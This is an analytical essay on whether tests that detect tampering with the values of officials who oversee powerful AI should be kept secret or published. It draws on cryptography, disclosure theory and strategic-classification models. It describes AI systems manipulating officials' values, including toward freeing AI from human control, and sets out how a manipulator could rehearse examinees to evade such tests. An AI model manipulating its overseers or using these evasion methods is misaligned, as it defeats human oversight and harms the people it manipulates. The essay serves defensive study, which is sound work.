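# Secret versus published tests for detecting manipulated values

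## What value tampering is and how a test might detect it

Value tampering is deliberately changing what a person cares about by means that bypass or corrupt their judgment. The manipulator may be an AI system pursuing its own ends or a person using one. The worry is greatest for people who direct powerful AI systems, such as company executives and government officials. As the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), if an AI system takes its goals from whatever one person wants, an attacker can misdirect the system by changing what that person wants instead of killing them.

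One possible safeguard is to test such people periodically for signs of tampering. But a manipulator who knows the test can prepare the person to pass it. This seems to favor a secret test, but secrets leak, and outsiders cannot easily check a secret test for errors or abuse. Cipher designers faced a similar choice and settled on Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small, replaceable key is public. It is an open question whether a test for tampered values could work the same way or would have to be entirely secret.

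### Tampering and honest changes of mind

An AI assistant can distort a person's beliefs, actions or values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a person deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, which is a false belief. It might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which distorts their action but leaves their beliefs and values unchanged. Or the person might understand the forest's ecological importance but, under pressure they don't notice, come to place economic needs above it. Only the last case changes their values, and it counts as tampering if someone intended the change. The paper uses "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person's judgments across many situations, so a new taste in restaurants would not qualify.

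People's values also change for good reasons. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that values are malleable by nature, that only some changes are legitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones. A natural way to tell the two apart is to look at how the change came about, regardless of whether the new view is good. Someone who spends months reading and arguing with friends, free to drop the new view at any point, has changed their mind legitimately, while a cult member worn down by isolation and drugs has not. Some cases fall in between, such as a person whose recommendation system feeds them months of videos on one theme. Nothing is forced on them, but they never set out in that direction and may find it hard to stop.

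Persuasion by argument can also count as tampering. Christiano endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation as ways for values to change. But if a brute-force search could find an argument that would convince someone to devote their life to maximising the complexity of the universe, he would not conclude that the change was probably fine. The problem seems to be that the searcher chose the argument because it persuades, whether or not it is sound.

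The word "deliberately" excludes accidental damage from the definition. For instance, a well-meaning AI system could corrupt a person's values by producing, at that person's request, moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A test might also detect this corruption, and keeping the test secret would matter much less because nobody would be preparing the person to pass it.

### Why attack may be easier than defence

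Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and AI safety, argued in 2018 that manipulators have a built-in advantage because they can measure their success. They can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started doing things that benefit the manipulator, and adjust. An AI system can learn to do this by trial and error. A defending AI system would have to learn to separate manipulation from useful information and discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference well enough to train on it. Cutting the person off from all outside contact would keep manipulators out, but it would also sacrifice the person's moral development.

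Dai also noted that people with simple, settled values can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change those values, while people who are unsure what matters and want to keep learning cannot. Christiano, who credits Dai with emphasising the problem, adds that a simple ideology may be easier to spread than a complex and subtle set of values, in which case people with subtle values could not fight back by copying the method.

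The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes a passage in which Dai imagined systems that would let anyone enter a conclusion and a target audience and get back the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Anyone joining a discussion would then risk having their values "hijacked". Experiments have since shown AI systems shifting people's opinions, but that still falls short of replacing what an experienced official cares about.

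A decent reply to Dai's argument is that if a manipulator's AI system can predict that a message will push an official towards some view, an equally capable system working for the official can predict it too. But good arguments also change people's views, so the defending system may see exactly where a message leads and still be unable to tell whether the official would be making a mistake by following it. This is particularly hard in ethics, where there is no agreed list of right answers to check against. Manipulation is easier to tell apart from honest discussion over many messages, because a manipulator pushes more consistently in one direction. That is some reason to look for tampering in the person over months, as well as in individual messages.

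### What exists so far

There are few direct proposals for testing people. There also appears to be no validated test for tampered values, meaning one shown to distinguish people whose values have been tampered with from people whose values haven't. Validation would be hard because it requires a group of people whose values are known to have been tampered with, and no ethics board would let researchers create one. One informal proposal is that every few months, AI developers re-screen the staff who talk to newly trained models. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) suggests employee interviews and anonymous feedback as ways to notice attitudes shifting across a company.

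Other work examines the AI system instead of the person. *HumanAgencyBench (2025)* scores AI assistants on whether they avoid manipulating a user's values. An assistant loses five points for directly pressuring the user to abandon a stated value and three for subtler steering, such as remarking that the value is unpopular. An assistant that scores well may be less likely to tamper with values, but its score doesn't show whether someone has already changed a person's values.

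The closest thing to a search for actual cases is a study by Sharma and colleagues, who used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for distorted value judgments, where a user systematically hands moral judgment over to the assistant. When they looked for signs of actual harm, they found users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018 percent. They found no cases of actual harm to value judgments, but they warn that this does not mean there were none. Their method relied on markers within the conversation, such as a user returning to express regret or resentment. Such markers are most likely to miss this kind of harm, because a person who has fully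 taken on new values may have no regret to express.

### One official and twenty items

No real test exists, so this section uses an invented one. In it, a government official has the authority to approve, restrict or shut down a powerful AI system. Every few months an examiner, the body that designs, gives and scores the test, gives the official 20 items. An item may be a question, a scenario or a choice that the examiner observes. One might describe a medical AI system that saves many lives but has begun to hide part of its reasoning from inspectors, and ask whether to switch it off. The examiner compares the answers with the official's earlier ones, going back to a test taken before they started the job. Officials disagree about hard cases, so comparing each official with their own past answers keeps an unusual but stable opinion from looking suspicious.

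The examiner looks for telltale answers, which are more likely to come from a tampered examinee (the person taking the test) than from an untampered one. Suppose, for illustration, that an untampered official gives a telltale answer on 10 percent of items and a tampered official on 30 percent, with each item independent of the others. Over 20 items, an untampered official would give two telltale answers on average and a tampered one six. If the examiner flags everyone who gives five or more, the test catches about 76 percent of tampered officials and raises false alarms on about 4 percent of untampered ones.

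Whether that is a good test depends on how common tampering is. If manipulators have tampered with one official in a hundred, testing 10,000 officials produces about 76 correct flags and about 430 false alarms. A flag would then justify opening an inquiry, but it would be a very poor reason to remove anyone from office.

More accurate items would improve the ratio but would not solve a deeper problem. Tampering concerns how a person's values changed, and the answers show only what those values are now. An official who has honestly reconsidered when to switch systems off may give the same answers as a tampered colleague. To tell them apart, the examiner would have to find out what the official had been reading and which AI systems they had been talking to. An examiner who treated every change as suspect would also teach officials to stop changing their minds, or at least to stop admitting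 it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* warns about blocking legitimate change in this way.

The wording of test items also matters, because people asked to state their values in free text often answer with slogans. *Full-Stack Alignment (2025)* gives "Family Values" as an example, and points out that such a phrase can signal group membership or stand for a worked-out position on child welfare. A test that compared slogans could therefore miss a change in an official's values, or report one when only the slogans had changed. Items that require a decision in a concrete case are probably safer.

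### The concealing examinee and the sincere examinee

A tampered official may know that their values have changed. For example, after long conversations with an AI system, an official might come to believe that the system should run free of human control. They remember thinking otherwise, are glad they changed their mind, and understand that they would lose their post if they admitted it. Such a person, whom we can call the concealing examinee, lies on the test as any disloyal insider would, but has the large advantage of remembering how they used to think. Keeping the items secret may therefore help less than one would expect, because the examinee can still work out how they would have answered a new question a year ago. They are most likely to slip on subjects they had no view on before their values changed.

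The sincere examinee doesn't know that anyone interfered and believes the new values came from their own reflection. They answer every item honestly, so a perfect lie detector would find nothing. The manipulator must do all the preparation, in one of two ways. One is to change only the values that the items don't probe. The other is to work ready-made opinions on the tested questions into ordinary conversation, so that the official sincerely gives the old answers to those 20 questions but reasons differently everywhere else. Both require knowing, or guessing well, what the examiner will ask, so secret items hinder this manipulator much more than they hinder an examinee who knowingly conceals their values.

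The best argument for publishing the test also comes from the case where the examinee answers sincerely. A sincere examinee passes only if their values really do produce ordinary answers. If the items covered every decision that mattered, a manipulator who wanted the examinee to pass would have little left worth changing, even if every item were public. But people seem quite capable of holding twenty sincere opinions that don't affect the rest of their thinking, so a short published test would be weak, though a very broad one might not be.

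### Goodhart pressure

Goodhart pressure, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the loss of a measure's accuracy when someone works to score well on it. Suppose a company wants its AI assistant to be helpful and counts how often users click a thumbs-up button. The count may track helpfulness fairly well until the company trains the assistant to raise it. The training then also rewards flattery, because flattery earns clicks too. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that in user feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got thumbs-up ratings at above-average rates. They acknowledge that some users may simply like to defer to a machine.

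The 20-item test is exposed to the same pressure. A manipulator who has the items and the scoring rule can have the official rehearse, which means practising against the test, or a copy of it, with feedback on the result. If rehearsal lowers the official's rate of telltale answers from 30 percent to the ordinary 10 percent, the share of tampered officials that the test catches drops from 76 percent to about 4 percent. That equals the false alarm rate, so a flag is no longer evidence of tampering. Publishing the test therefore extends Dai's asymmetry, because the manipulator, who could already check whether the target had accepted the new values, can now also check whether the target will evade detection.

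### What an examiner can hide

Secrecy can cover some parts of a test and not others. There are five things that an examiner might keep from examinees and manipulators:

- That a test exists. The examiner could write a routine request, have it arrive on the official's desk among real ones, and watch what the official decides. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models a similar arrangement for AI agents that cannot tell a trial from the real task. A misaligned agent then has reason to act on its own aims during the trial, in case the task is real, and so gives itself away. A concealing official would face the same dilemma.
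- Its method. The official may know that a test takes place without knowing whether the examiner scores the answers themselves, the time taken over each, or the consistency between items that look unrelated.
- Its items. The examiner can publish everything else, including sample questions, and hold back the 20 for the next sitting.
- Its scoring rule, meaning which answers count as telltale and how many of them trigger a flag.
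- Its timing, or the choice of examinee. The official may know the whole test but not when it will come, or which of several officials will have to sit it.

Some of these secrets are harder to replace than others after a leak. An examiner can pick a new test date in a minute and, with a large bank of items from which to draw each test, can replace 20 leaked items by the next sitting. A leaked scoring rule is harder to replace, because only some answers indicate tampering and the examiner cannot choose which. A leaked method might take years to replace, if the examiner could find another at all.

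## The argument from cryptography

Kerckhoffs's principle began as advice to the French army. Commanders in the 1880s sent orders by telegraph, which an enemy could intercept, and this meant that many officers had to share one cipher. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught in Paris, listed six requirements for such a cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The most famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He also wanted users to be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the principle often forget the part about changing the key. That part matters a great deal for tests, because much of what an examiner might want to hide is hard to change.

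### Why cipher designers assume that the enemy knows the design

Kerckhoffs's main reason was that designs leak. The French army used a secret code dictionary, and he wanted to abolish it because too many people would have to hold a copy. If every commander carried one, the enemy could capture a copy in any battle, even if nobody was a traitor.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same point an assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he supposes that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this pessimistic and therefore safe, and also realistic in the long run, since designers must expect the enemy to find out eventually. Hiding the design can also add less security than lengthening the key. A codebreaker who isn't sure which of three ciphers is in use can treat the choice as one more part of the key. This triples the number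 of possibilities, while adding one random letter to the key multiplies it by 26.

Keys are also much easier to replace than designs. If a key leaks, the users only have to agree on a new one, whereas the leak of a design that had to stay secret means they need a new system, which everyone has to learn.

Finally, published designs attract critics. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Crypto-Gram* (2002) that outside experts had found flaws in every secretly developed cipher system he could think of once they saw it, including two from the US National Security Agency. *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) likewise argues that open analysis exposes weaknesses the designers never thought of. Outside testing has also exposed flaws in devices that check people. Schneier describes how the Japanese cryptographer Tsutomu Matsumoto and his students made fake fingers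 from gelatin, using about ten dollars' worth of supplies. The fingers fooled all eleven commercial fingerprint readers they tried, about 80 percent of the time. The manufacturers had maintained for years that this was almost impossible.

Schneier advises keeping as few secrets as possible, because each secret a system depends on is another point where it can fail. His example is airline security, which depends on dozens of secrets, such as the design of the cockpit door and the rules for choosing which passengers to search. Different groups of people know different secrets, and an attacker may need only one. Cipher designers can put everything that must stay secret into a key. Schneier saw no way to do that for an airline, and it isn't obvious that an examiner could do it for a value test.

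### Splitting the test into a public design and a secret key

In the example of the official and the 20 items, the examiner might publish the method and the scoring rule, including the threshold of five telltale answers. The secret key would be the 20 items drawn for the next sitting and its date. After each sitting, the examiner would draw new items and pick a new date. The rest of the item bank would also have to stay secret, unless it were so large that nobody could prepare for all of it.

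Shannon's theory gives some guidance on how often to change the items. A cipher with only one possible key provides no secrecy, and neither does a test that uses the same 20 items every time, once they have leaked. Perfect secrecy is the other extreme, where an enemy who intercepts a message learns nothing new about its contents. Shannon proved that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a steady stream of messages uses up key as fast as it is sent. The equivalent for an examiner would be to use each item only once.

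Cryptographic theory is less useful to an examiner who wants to hide that a test exists, for instance by mixing invented requests with an official's real ones. Shannon left systems that conceal the existence of a message, such as invisible ink, out of his theory because he considered them mainly a psychological problem. Kerckhoffs's reasoning implies that an examiner may disguise tests this way but should expect officials to hear about the method.

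The official's own past answers fit neither half of the split. The examiner has to keep them secret, because a manipulator who stole them would know exactly which opinions to imitate. But they are a poor key because nobody can replace them. Once the official's values have changed, it is too late to record the old ones again. Fingerprints have the same weakness. Matsumoto could also make a working fake from a print left on glass, and a person whose fingerprint has been copied cannot replace it.

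Kerckhoffs's principle permits publishing the design but doesn't require it. Schneier thinks publishing is worthwhile if outsiders are able and willing to evaluate the design, and if other people on the same side can use what they learn. He would keep missile guidance methods classified, because publishing them would help enemies and few friends. The case for publishing looks stronger for value tests, since many governments and AI companies would need one. Specialists in questionnaires and lie detection could also criticise the design, although they would find it hard to prove their criticisms right.

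### Where the analogy fails

If an army picks its cipher keys at random, an enemy who has captured a thousand of them still knows nothing about tomorrow's. Test items, however, are related because they all probe the same values, so an official who has rehearsed ten dilemmas about switching off AI systems has learned something about the eleventh. Suppose that practice on leaked items lowers a tampered official's rate of telltale answers on unseen items from 30 percent to 20 percent. The test then catches about 37 percent of tampered officials instead of 76 percent, even though none of the items in use has leaked. This effect is limited for examinees who answer sincerely, because their ordinary answers have to come from their real values, but it has no limit for those who conceal their values.

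There is also no proof that a value test is hard to beat. Most ciphers in everyday use lack a proof of perfect secrecy too, but experts have attacked them in public for years and failed. A value test would start without that record, and the record would be difficult to build. A codebreaker can show that a cipher is weak by reading a message, but critics of a value test would have no known cases of tampering to check it against, and neither would anyone trying to validate it. Volunteers could play the concealing examinee by adopting a set of values on paper and trying to hide them, but it is hard to see how anyone could play the sincere one.

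Replacing a used-up item bank would take far more work than replacing a key. The examiner would have to write new items and try them on untampered people to learn how often those people give telltale answers, and every trial would show the items to more people. Even for ciphers, Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys at will a "deceptive advantage", because an army in the middle of a long campaign may not manage it. The examiner also may not know when the items need replacing. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, pointed out that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice a break-in on their computer. The theft of an item bank could also go unnoticed, so the examiner would have to replace items on a schedule without waiting for evidence of a leak.

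The worst failure would be a weak test whose items are kept secret. Kerckhoffs tells of an enciphered dispatch that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and he read it within hours. The cipher was so weak that keeping the key safe didn't protect the message. If tampered officials gave telltale answers on 12 percent of items instead of 30, while untampered ones stayed at 10, the 20-item test would catch about 8 percent of the tampered officials and flag 4 percent of the others. Those rates would be the same even if nobody outside the examiner's office had ever seen an item.

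### When disclosure helps the defence

Soldiers tend to believe in secrecy, but cryptographers usually don't. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the law professor Peter Swire tries to explain when each side is right. He imagines a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but badly against the second if the first survived or had friends watching. Swire concludes that secrecy helps less the more often attackers can try, the more they learn from each attempt and the more easily they can share what they learn.

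If the items on a value test are secret, a manipulator gets few attempts at beating it. An official sits the test a few times a year, and the manipulator may learn only whether the examiner raised a flag. If the items were published, the manipulator could rehearse the official as often as it liked. Aitel and Swire debated much the same question about software in a mailing-list exchange. Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as an attack requires, and Swire answered that this isn't so when the program runs on somebody else's machine. A test that only the examiner can score limits attempts in the same way, at least until a manipulator builds a good enough imitation of it.

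Value tests do badly on communication, because an AI system that advises hundreds of officials can hear about hundreds of sittings and pool what it learns. Swire found that knowledge of new attacks often spreads slowly among ordinary hackers, many of whom follow scripts they don't understand. But he thought anyone facing a determined and capable enemy should assume the enemy knows every known flaw. Someone trying to control the people in charge of powerful AI systems is probably that kind of enemy.

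Defenders can restore the surprise by moving the pits at random, but Swire warns that the choice has to be truly random. The Germans set up their Enigma cipher machine under a rule that, at one important stage, no letter could stand for its neighbour in the alphabet. They meant to prevent easy guesses, but the Allies discovered the rule and had fewer combinations to try. An examiner who insisted on exactly two shutdown dilemmas in every test would make a similar mistake.

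A hidden camera differs from a pit because a burglar can walk past the camera many times without noticing it, so Swire thought surveillance could often stay secret even where attacks repeat. An invented request on an official's desk can stay secret in the same way until the examiner acts on the result, which may reveal that the request was a test. British intelligence faced this problem in the First World War after decoding a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Using the telegram could have revealed that the British could read German codes, so they made it look like a leak from within the Mexican government. An examiner who removed an official for failing a hidden item would likewise be tempted to invent another reason for the removal.

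Swire later published a fuller model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. It sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. When disclosure mainly helps defenders, Swire calls the case "open source", and when it mainly helps attackers, "military". If it helps both a lot, the sensible course is "information sharing" within a limited group. If it helps neither much, the information might as well be in the public domain. A rough application to value tests might look like this:

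| Part of the test | Help to manipulators if published | Help to the defence if published | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | Some | Large, because critics can find errors | Open source |
| Scoring rule | Large | Large | Information sharing |
| Items for the next sitting | Very large | Small | Military |
| Date of the next sitting | Some | Almost none | Military |
| Items already used and retired | Some, as hints about new ones | Large | Information sharing, or publication after a delay |

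The table departs from Kerckhoffs's principle on the scoring rule. A manipulator who knows that five telltale answers trigger a flag knows that four are safe, so there is a case for showing the rule only to trusted reviewers. Models of hidden rules can make the judgement about whether to restrict it more precise.

The entries in any such table are guesses, and for value tests nobody has data to base them on. On the security blog Shostack + Friends, the post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) objects that estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire allows, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that this is often hard to estimate.

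Research on software doesn't settle the matter either. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* argues from a mathematical model that, under reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally. If so, the choice between secrecy and publication depends on whatever else favors one side. In value testing, that might be the advantage Dai described, since manipulators can measure their success and critics of the test mostly cannot.

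### Pavlovic's argument for obscurity

In *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic uses game theory to argue against Kerckhoffs's principle. In a game of imperfect information, such as poker between old acquaintances, each player knows how the other plays but can't see their cards. In a game of incomplete information, the players don't know each other's habits either. Kerckhoffs and Shannon treat security as the first kind of game, where the attacker knows the system's design, which Pavlovic compares to a lock, and only the key is hidden. Pavlovic thinks security is the second kind, so a defender gains by studying the attacker's methods and obscuring their own.

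He accepts that it is hard to hide how a lock works. People who can run a program can usually work out what it does. DVD makers, for instance, had to put the decryption key on every disc and could only hide where it was. Their cipher was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key by brute force within 18 seconds. A value test has a similar problem because the examiner has to show it to the people it is meant to catch.

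Pavlovic's more original suggestion concerns attackers who know the design but can't think of a way to beat it. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but can find any attack that exists. He proposes to measure how hard an attack is to invent by counting the steps needed by the shortest program that turns a description of the system into a working attack. Requiring the shortest program is meant to exclude one that simply contains the finished attack. A system would be "logically secure" if that number were large for every attack on it. His example is a cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P differs from NP, a conjecture in computer science that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for years.

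A value test might be secure in this way. A manipulator who knew the whole design would still have to invent a way to change an official's important decisions without changing the official's answers to items the manipulator hadn't seen. But no one has calculated how hard this would be for any test, and Pavlovic left much of the theory for later work. His suggestion also assumes that attackers have limited ingenuity, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that can generate and try enormous numbers of approaches.

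Pavlovic also argues that defenders do better once the attacker is inside. An attacker outside a fortress needs to find only one gap in its walls, but an intruder already inside must hide every trace from the defender. Tampering has already happened by the time of the test, so this seems to favour the examiner, who could look for traces in many kinds of decisions. But checking more traces also produces more false alarms. If an examiner checks 20 independent traces, each of which appears in 1 percent of untampered officials, and treats any single trace as proof, about 18 percent of untampered officials will fail. He warns that profiling is prone to false alarms and says thresholds should be high, which removes part of the examiner's advantage.

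Pavlovic also describes a game in which two players push at each other's borders with equal forces. A defender who only answers each push loses, because the attacker can see where the defence is weakest, but one who gives up a little ground as bait and watches how the attacker takes it wins in the long run. The result assumes the attacker always takes the bait, and Pavlovic calls the game a toy model. Still, an examiner could borrow the idea by deliberately leaking ten items and mixing them with ten secret ones. If rehearsal worked only on the leaked items, a prepared official would give about one telltale answer on those and three on the secret ones. That gap could easily arise by chance in one sitting, but chance would become a less likely explanation if the gap recurred over several.

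### Secrecy as an extra layer

The best argument for secrecy accepts Kerckhoffs's principle. The examiner would build a test that works even if everyone knows its design, then hide the design anyway. The Center for Education and Research in Information Assurance and Security (CERIAS) argues that this secrecy makes an attacker work harder. It may also expose attackers, because they have to probe the system to learn what they are missing. For example, an official who keeps asking colleagues which answers raised questions would alert the examiner. The encyclopedia article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steve Bellovin on a case where a secret design slowed codebreakers. The British attack on Enigma stalled for a time because the British didn't know how the keyboard connected to the rotors.

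The better objection to hiding a test's design as an extra layer of protection is that it keeps out the critics who would have found the design's faults. Locksmiths knew for more than a century that someone with one office key and access to its lock could make a master key for the whole building. As Schneier recounts in *Internet Shield* (2003), the public learned of this only when an AT&T researcher published the method. Until then, customers had no reason to demand better locks. Schneier's warning about extra secrets applies less well here, since it concerns secrets whose loss would break the system, and a test that works without the extra layer suffers no great harm from losing it. Bellovin accepted that a secret design is one more hurdle but warned against relying on it.

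Showing the design to a group of trusted reviewers would recover some of the criticism that secrecy prevents. The reviewers could also check whether secrecy is only an extra layer of protection by giving the full design to people hired to beat the test and seeing how many it still catches. If the catch rate falls sharply, the test was relying on secrecy. For value tests, this trial could cover only examinees who knowingly hide their views, so the examiner would still have to guess how the test performs on sincere ones.

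## Mathematical models of hidden and published rules

Unlike a codebreaker, someone facing a value test wants a particular verdict and can change how they appear to get it. Computer scientists and economists have modeled this situation, and several of their models directly address whether whoever sets a rule should publish it. The results conflict, mostly because the models differ on who needs to prepare for the test and how much effort that takes.

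### A rule that people can see and game

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could in theory use book counts to choose its pupils. Parents who learned of this could buy books and leave them unread. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between an examiner and the people being judged. The examiner publishes a rule for who passes, and each person may then change their features, meaning whatever the examiner observes about them. They do so only if passing is worth more to them than the money or effort the change requires. The examiner succeeds when the verdict matches what the person deserved before changing anything.

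The examiner can predict how people will respond and set the rule to allow for it. A school that expects every family to be able to afford 100 extra books could require 100 more than the number it cares about. Deserving families then have to buy books too, which is wasteful, but the school still classifies families correctly. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little.

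Like Kerckhoffs, they wanted rules that still work once published, partly because outsiders can often work out a rule by watching its decisions. But they accepted that in some cases the analysis might show that an examiner can't do well without secrecy.

In a value test, the features are the official's answers, the rule is the items and their scoring, and the cost is the effort of rehearsing.

### The price of opacity

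An examiner might try to have it both ways by designing a rule that can withstand gaming and then hiding it anyway. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that this can backfire. They write f for the rule and f̂ for people's estimate of it. Then err(f, f̂) is the share of people the examiner misjudges when people respond to their estimate, and err(f, f) is the share when they know the rule. The price of opacity is the difference:

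err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

If it is positive, hiding the rule caused extra mistakes.

In a simple example, everyone has a score, and people whose original score is at least 0 deserve to pass. Passing adds 2 to a person's payoff, and each unit they raise their score subtracts 1, so nobody will raise it by more than 2 units. The examiner therefore publishes a cutoff of 2. Someone at 0.5 raises their score by 1.5 and passes. Someone at −0.5 would need to raise theirs by 2.5, so they leave it unchanged and fail. If we assume that a person at exactly 0, who breaks even, also raises their score, the rule makes no mistakes.

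Now suppose the examiner hides the cutoff of 2 and everyone believes it is 1.9. Everyone who starts between 0 and 1.9, including the person at 0.5, moves up to 1.9 and fails. The few already between 1.9 and 2 see no reason to move, so they fail too. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the examiner wrongly fails about 48 percent of the population because everyone's guess was 0.1 too low. Guessing too high does much less damage. If everyone believes the cutoff is 2.1, only the people between 0 and 0.1 give up, about 4 percent of the population.

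Ghalme and colleagues simulated almost exactly this population, with each person estimating the cutoff from a sample of other people's results. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when people had seen only a few results. It fell to about 0.3 once they had seen around 100, and hardly fell further with larger samples. In data on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points for small samples and about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions.

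Hiding a rule doesn't always reduce accuracy. In this model, whenever hiding the rule changes someone's verdict, it turns a pass into a fail. That is a new mistake if the person deserved to pass and a correction if they didn't. The corrections can't outnumber the published rule's mistakes. So if hiding the rule changes the verdict for 10 percent of people, and the published rule misjudged 3 percent, hiding it corrects the verdict for at most 3 percent and adds mistakes for at least 7 percent. The error rate therefore rises by at least 4 percentage points.

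The damage also depends on the examiner not knowing what people believe. An examiner who knew that everyone believed the cutoff was 1.9 could lower the real cutoff to 1.9, and would then wrongly pass only the people between −0.1 and 0.

### Officials who have no need to prepare

In the example on the line, the price of opacity comes entirely from deserving people who had to raise their scores to pass. An untampered official shouldn't have to change their answers to pass. On the 20-item test, untampered officials give two telltale answers on average without preparing, and the threshold for a flag is five. If only tampered officials need to change their answers, hiding the test can change only the verdicts on them, and every change is a correction, so the price of opacity is negative.

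If hiding the items prevents full rehearsal, the test still catches 76 percent of tampered officials instead of 4 percent. With one tampered official in a hundred, this lowers the overall error rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The reduction is small only because tampering is rare in this example.

Making the test stricter, the usual remedy for a published rule, works badly here because it relies on deserving people making an effort to meet the stricter standard, and untampered officials have no reason to rehearse. If the examiner flagged everyone with three telltale answers instead of five, about 32 percent of untampered officials would fail. The lower threshold still wouldn't help against full rehearsal, because no threshold can separate two groups that give telltale answers at the same rate.

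Raising the pass mark also works only if gaming the test takes a lot of effort. In the example, nobody below 0 passes because the last stretch would take more effort than passing is worth. An AI system that already talks to an official every day could rehearse in those conversations with almost no extra effort, and a concealing examinee might need only an evening of practice. Two of the main assumptions behind the models that favour publication therefore don't hold for value tests.

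### Fear of false alarms

This conclusion changes if untampered officials prepare anyway, and false alarms may give them good reason to. The 20-item test raises a false alarm on about 4 percent of untampered officials at each sitting. With four sittings a year and independent errors, about 16 percent would get at least one false alarm within a year and about 59 percent within five years. An official who understood this might start giving whatever answers they thought the examiner wanted.

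People who have to guess a hidden rule could easily guess wrong. Ghalme and colleagues describe a Prosper borrower who would have got a loan by reporting their true details. Nearly all of the borrower's contacts had been refused, so the borrower inferred the wrong rule, changed their details to fit it and was refused. An official who wrongly believed that the examiner disliked any mention of costs might likewise drop costs from their answers. Since the examiner compares each official with their own record, trying to look normal could itself produce answers that look manipulated.

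Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, study how fear of failing a stress test distorts banks' behaviour. In these tests, a regulator uses a model to estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis. Regulators such as the US Federal Reserve must decide how much of the model to show the banks. In the paper, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from that choice only if the asset's value in a crisis is high enough.

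If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is good enough to pass, even when the bank knows that the asset is bad. If the regulator hides the estimate, the bank has to weigh its chances. Let u be the bank's gain if it invests and passes, c the cost of failing and p the probability of passing. The bank invests only if

p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0

which means that p must be at least c / (u + c). Banks with good assets are more likely to pass, so secrecy mostly deters bad investments. But if failing is expensive enough, it deters good ones too.

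An untampered official who has honestly changed their mind faces a similar choice. Suppose they value speaking and acting on the new view at 1 and an inquiry at −10. They will be open about the change only if they think they have at least a 91 percent chance of not being flagged. Otherwise they will keep repeating their old opinions on the test, and perhaps in their work. The good decisions that officials are afraid to make correspond to the bank's lost investments.

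Leitner and Williams find that either hiding or revealing the model can be better when the pass mark is fixed. If the regulator can choose the pass mark, hiding the model is always better than revealing it fully, because the regulator can make the test easier until banks are no longer too cautious. The examiner of officials could do this by raising the threshold for a flag from five telltale answers to seven. An untampered official's chance of a false alarm over five years would fall from 59 percent to about 5 percent, but the share of tampered officials caught at each sitting would also fall, from 76 percent to 39 percent.

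That trade is probably worse for value tests than for banks. An easy secret test still does some good in banking because a bank that knows it holds a bad asset fears being found out. A sincere examinee has no such fear, so the test can deter only the manipulator, and only if the manipulator has something to lose when an examinee is flagged. The result also assumes that the regulator can fit the pass mark to each bank. Leitner and Williams show that full transparency beats full secrecy if banks differ enough and all face the same mark. Officials also differ in how much they have to lose, as an inquiry that would end one person's career might be a nuisance to someone about to retire.

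### Releasing part of the rule

An examiner can also reveal part of the rule. In the stress test model, the regulator might announce which assets its model rates especially highly and stay silent about the rest. Banks will exploit this by buying the announced assets even when they know the model overrates them. But they will also take the regulator's silence about any other asset as a slightly bad sign and be more careful with it. Leitner and Williams find that this kind of partial disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk, or when a shortage of capital does little harm.

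The equivalent for officials would be a published list of opinions that never count as signs of manipulation, such as views on departmental budgets. Officials could then change their minds on those subjects without worrying. The list would also show a manipulator which values it could change without risk of detection, so the list should contain only subjects that matter little to a manipulator.

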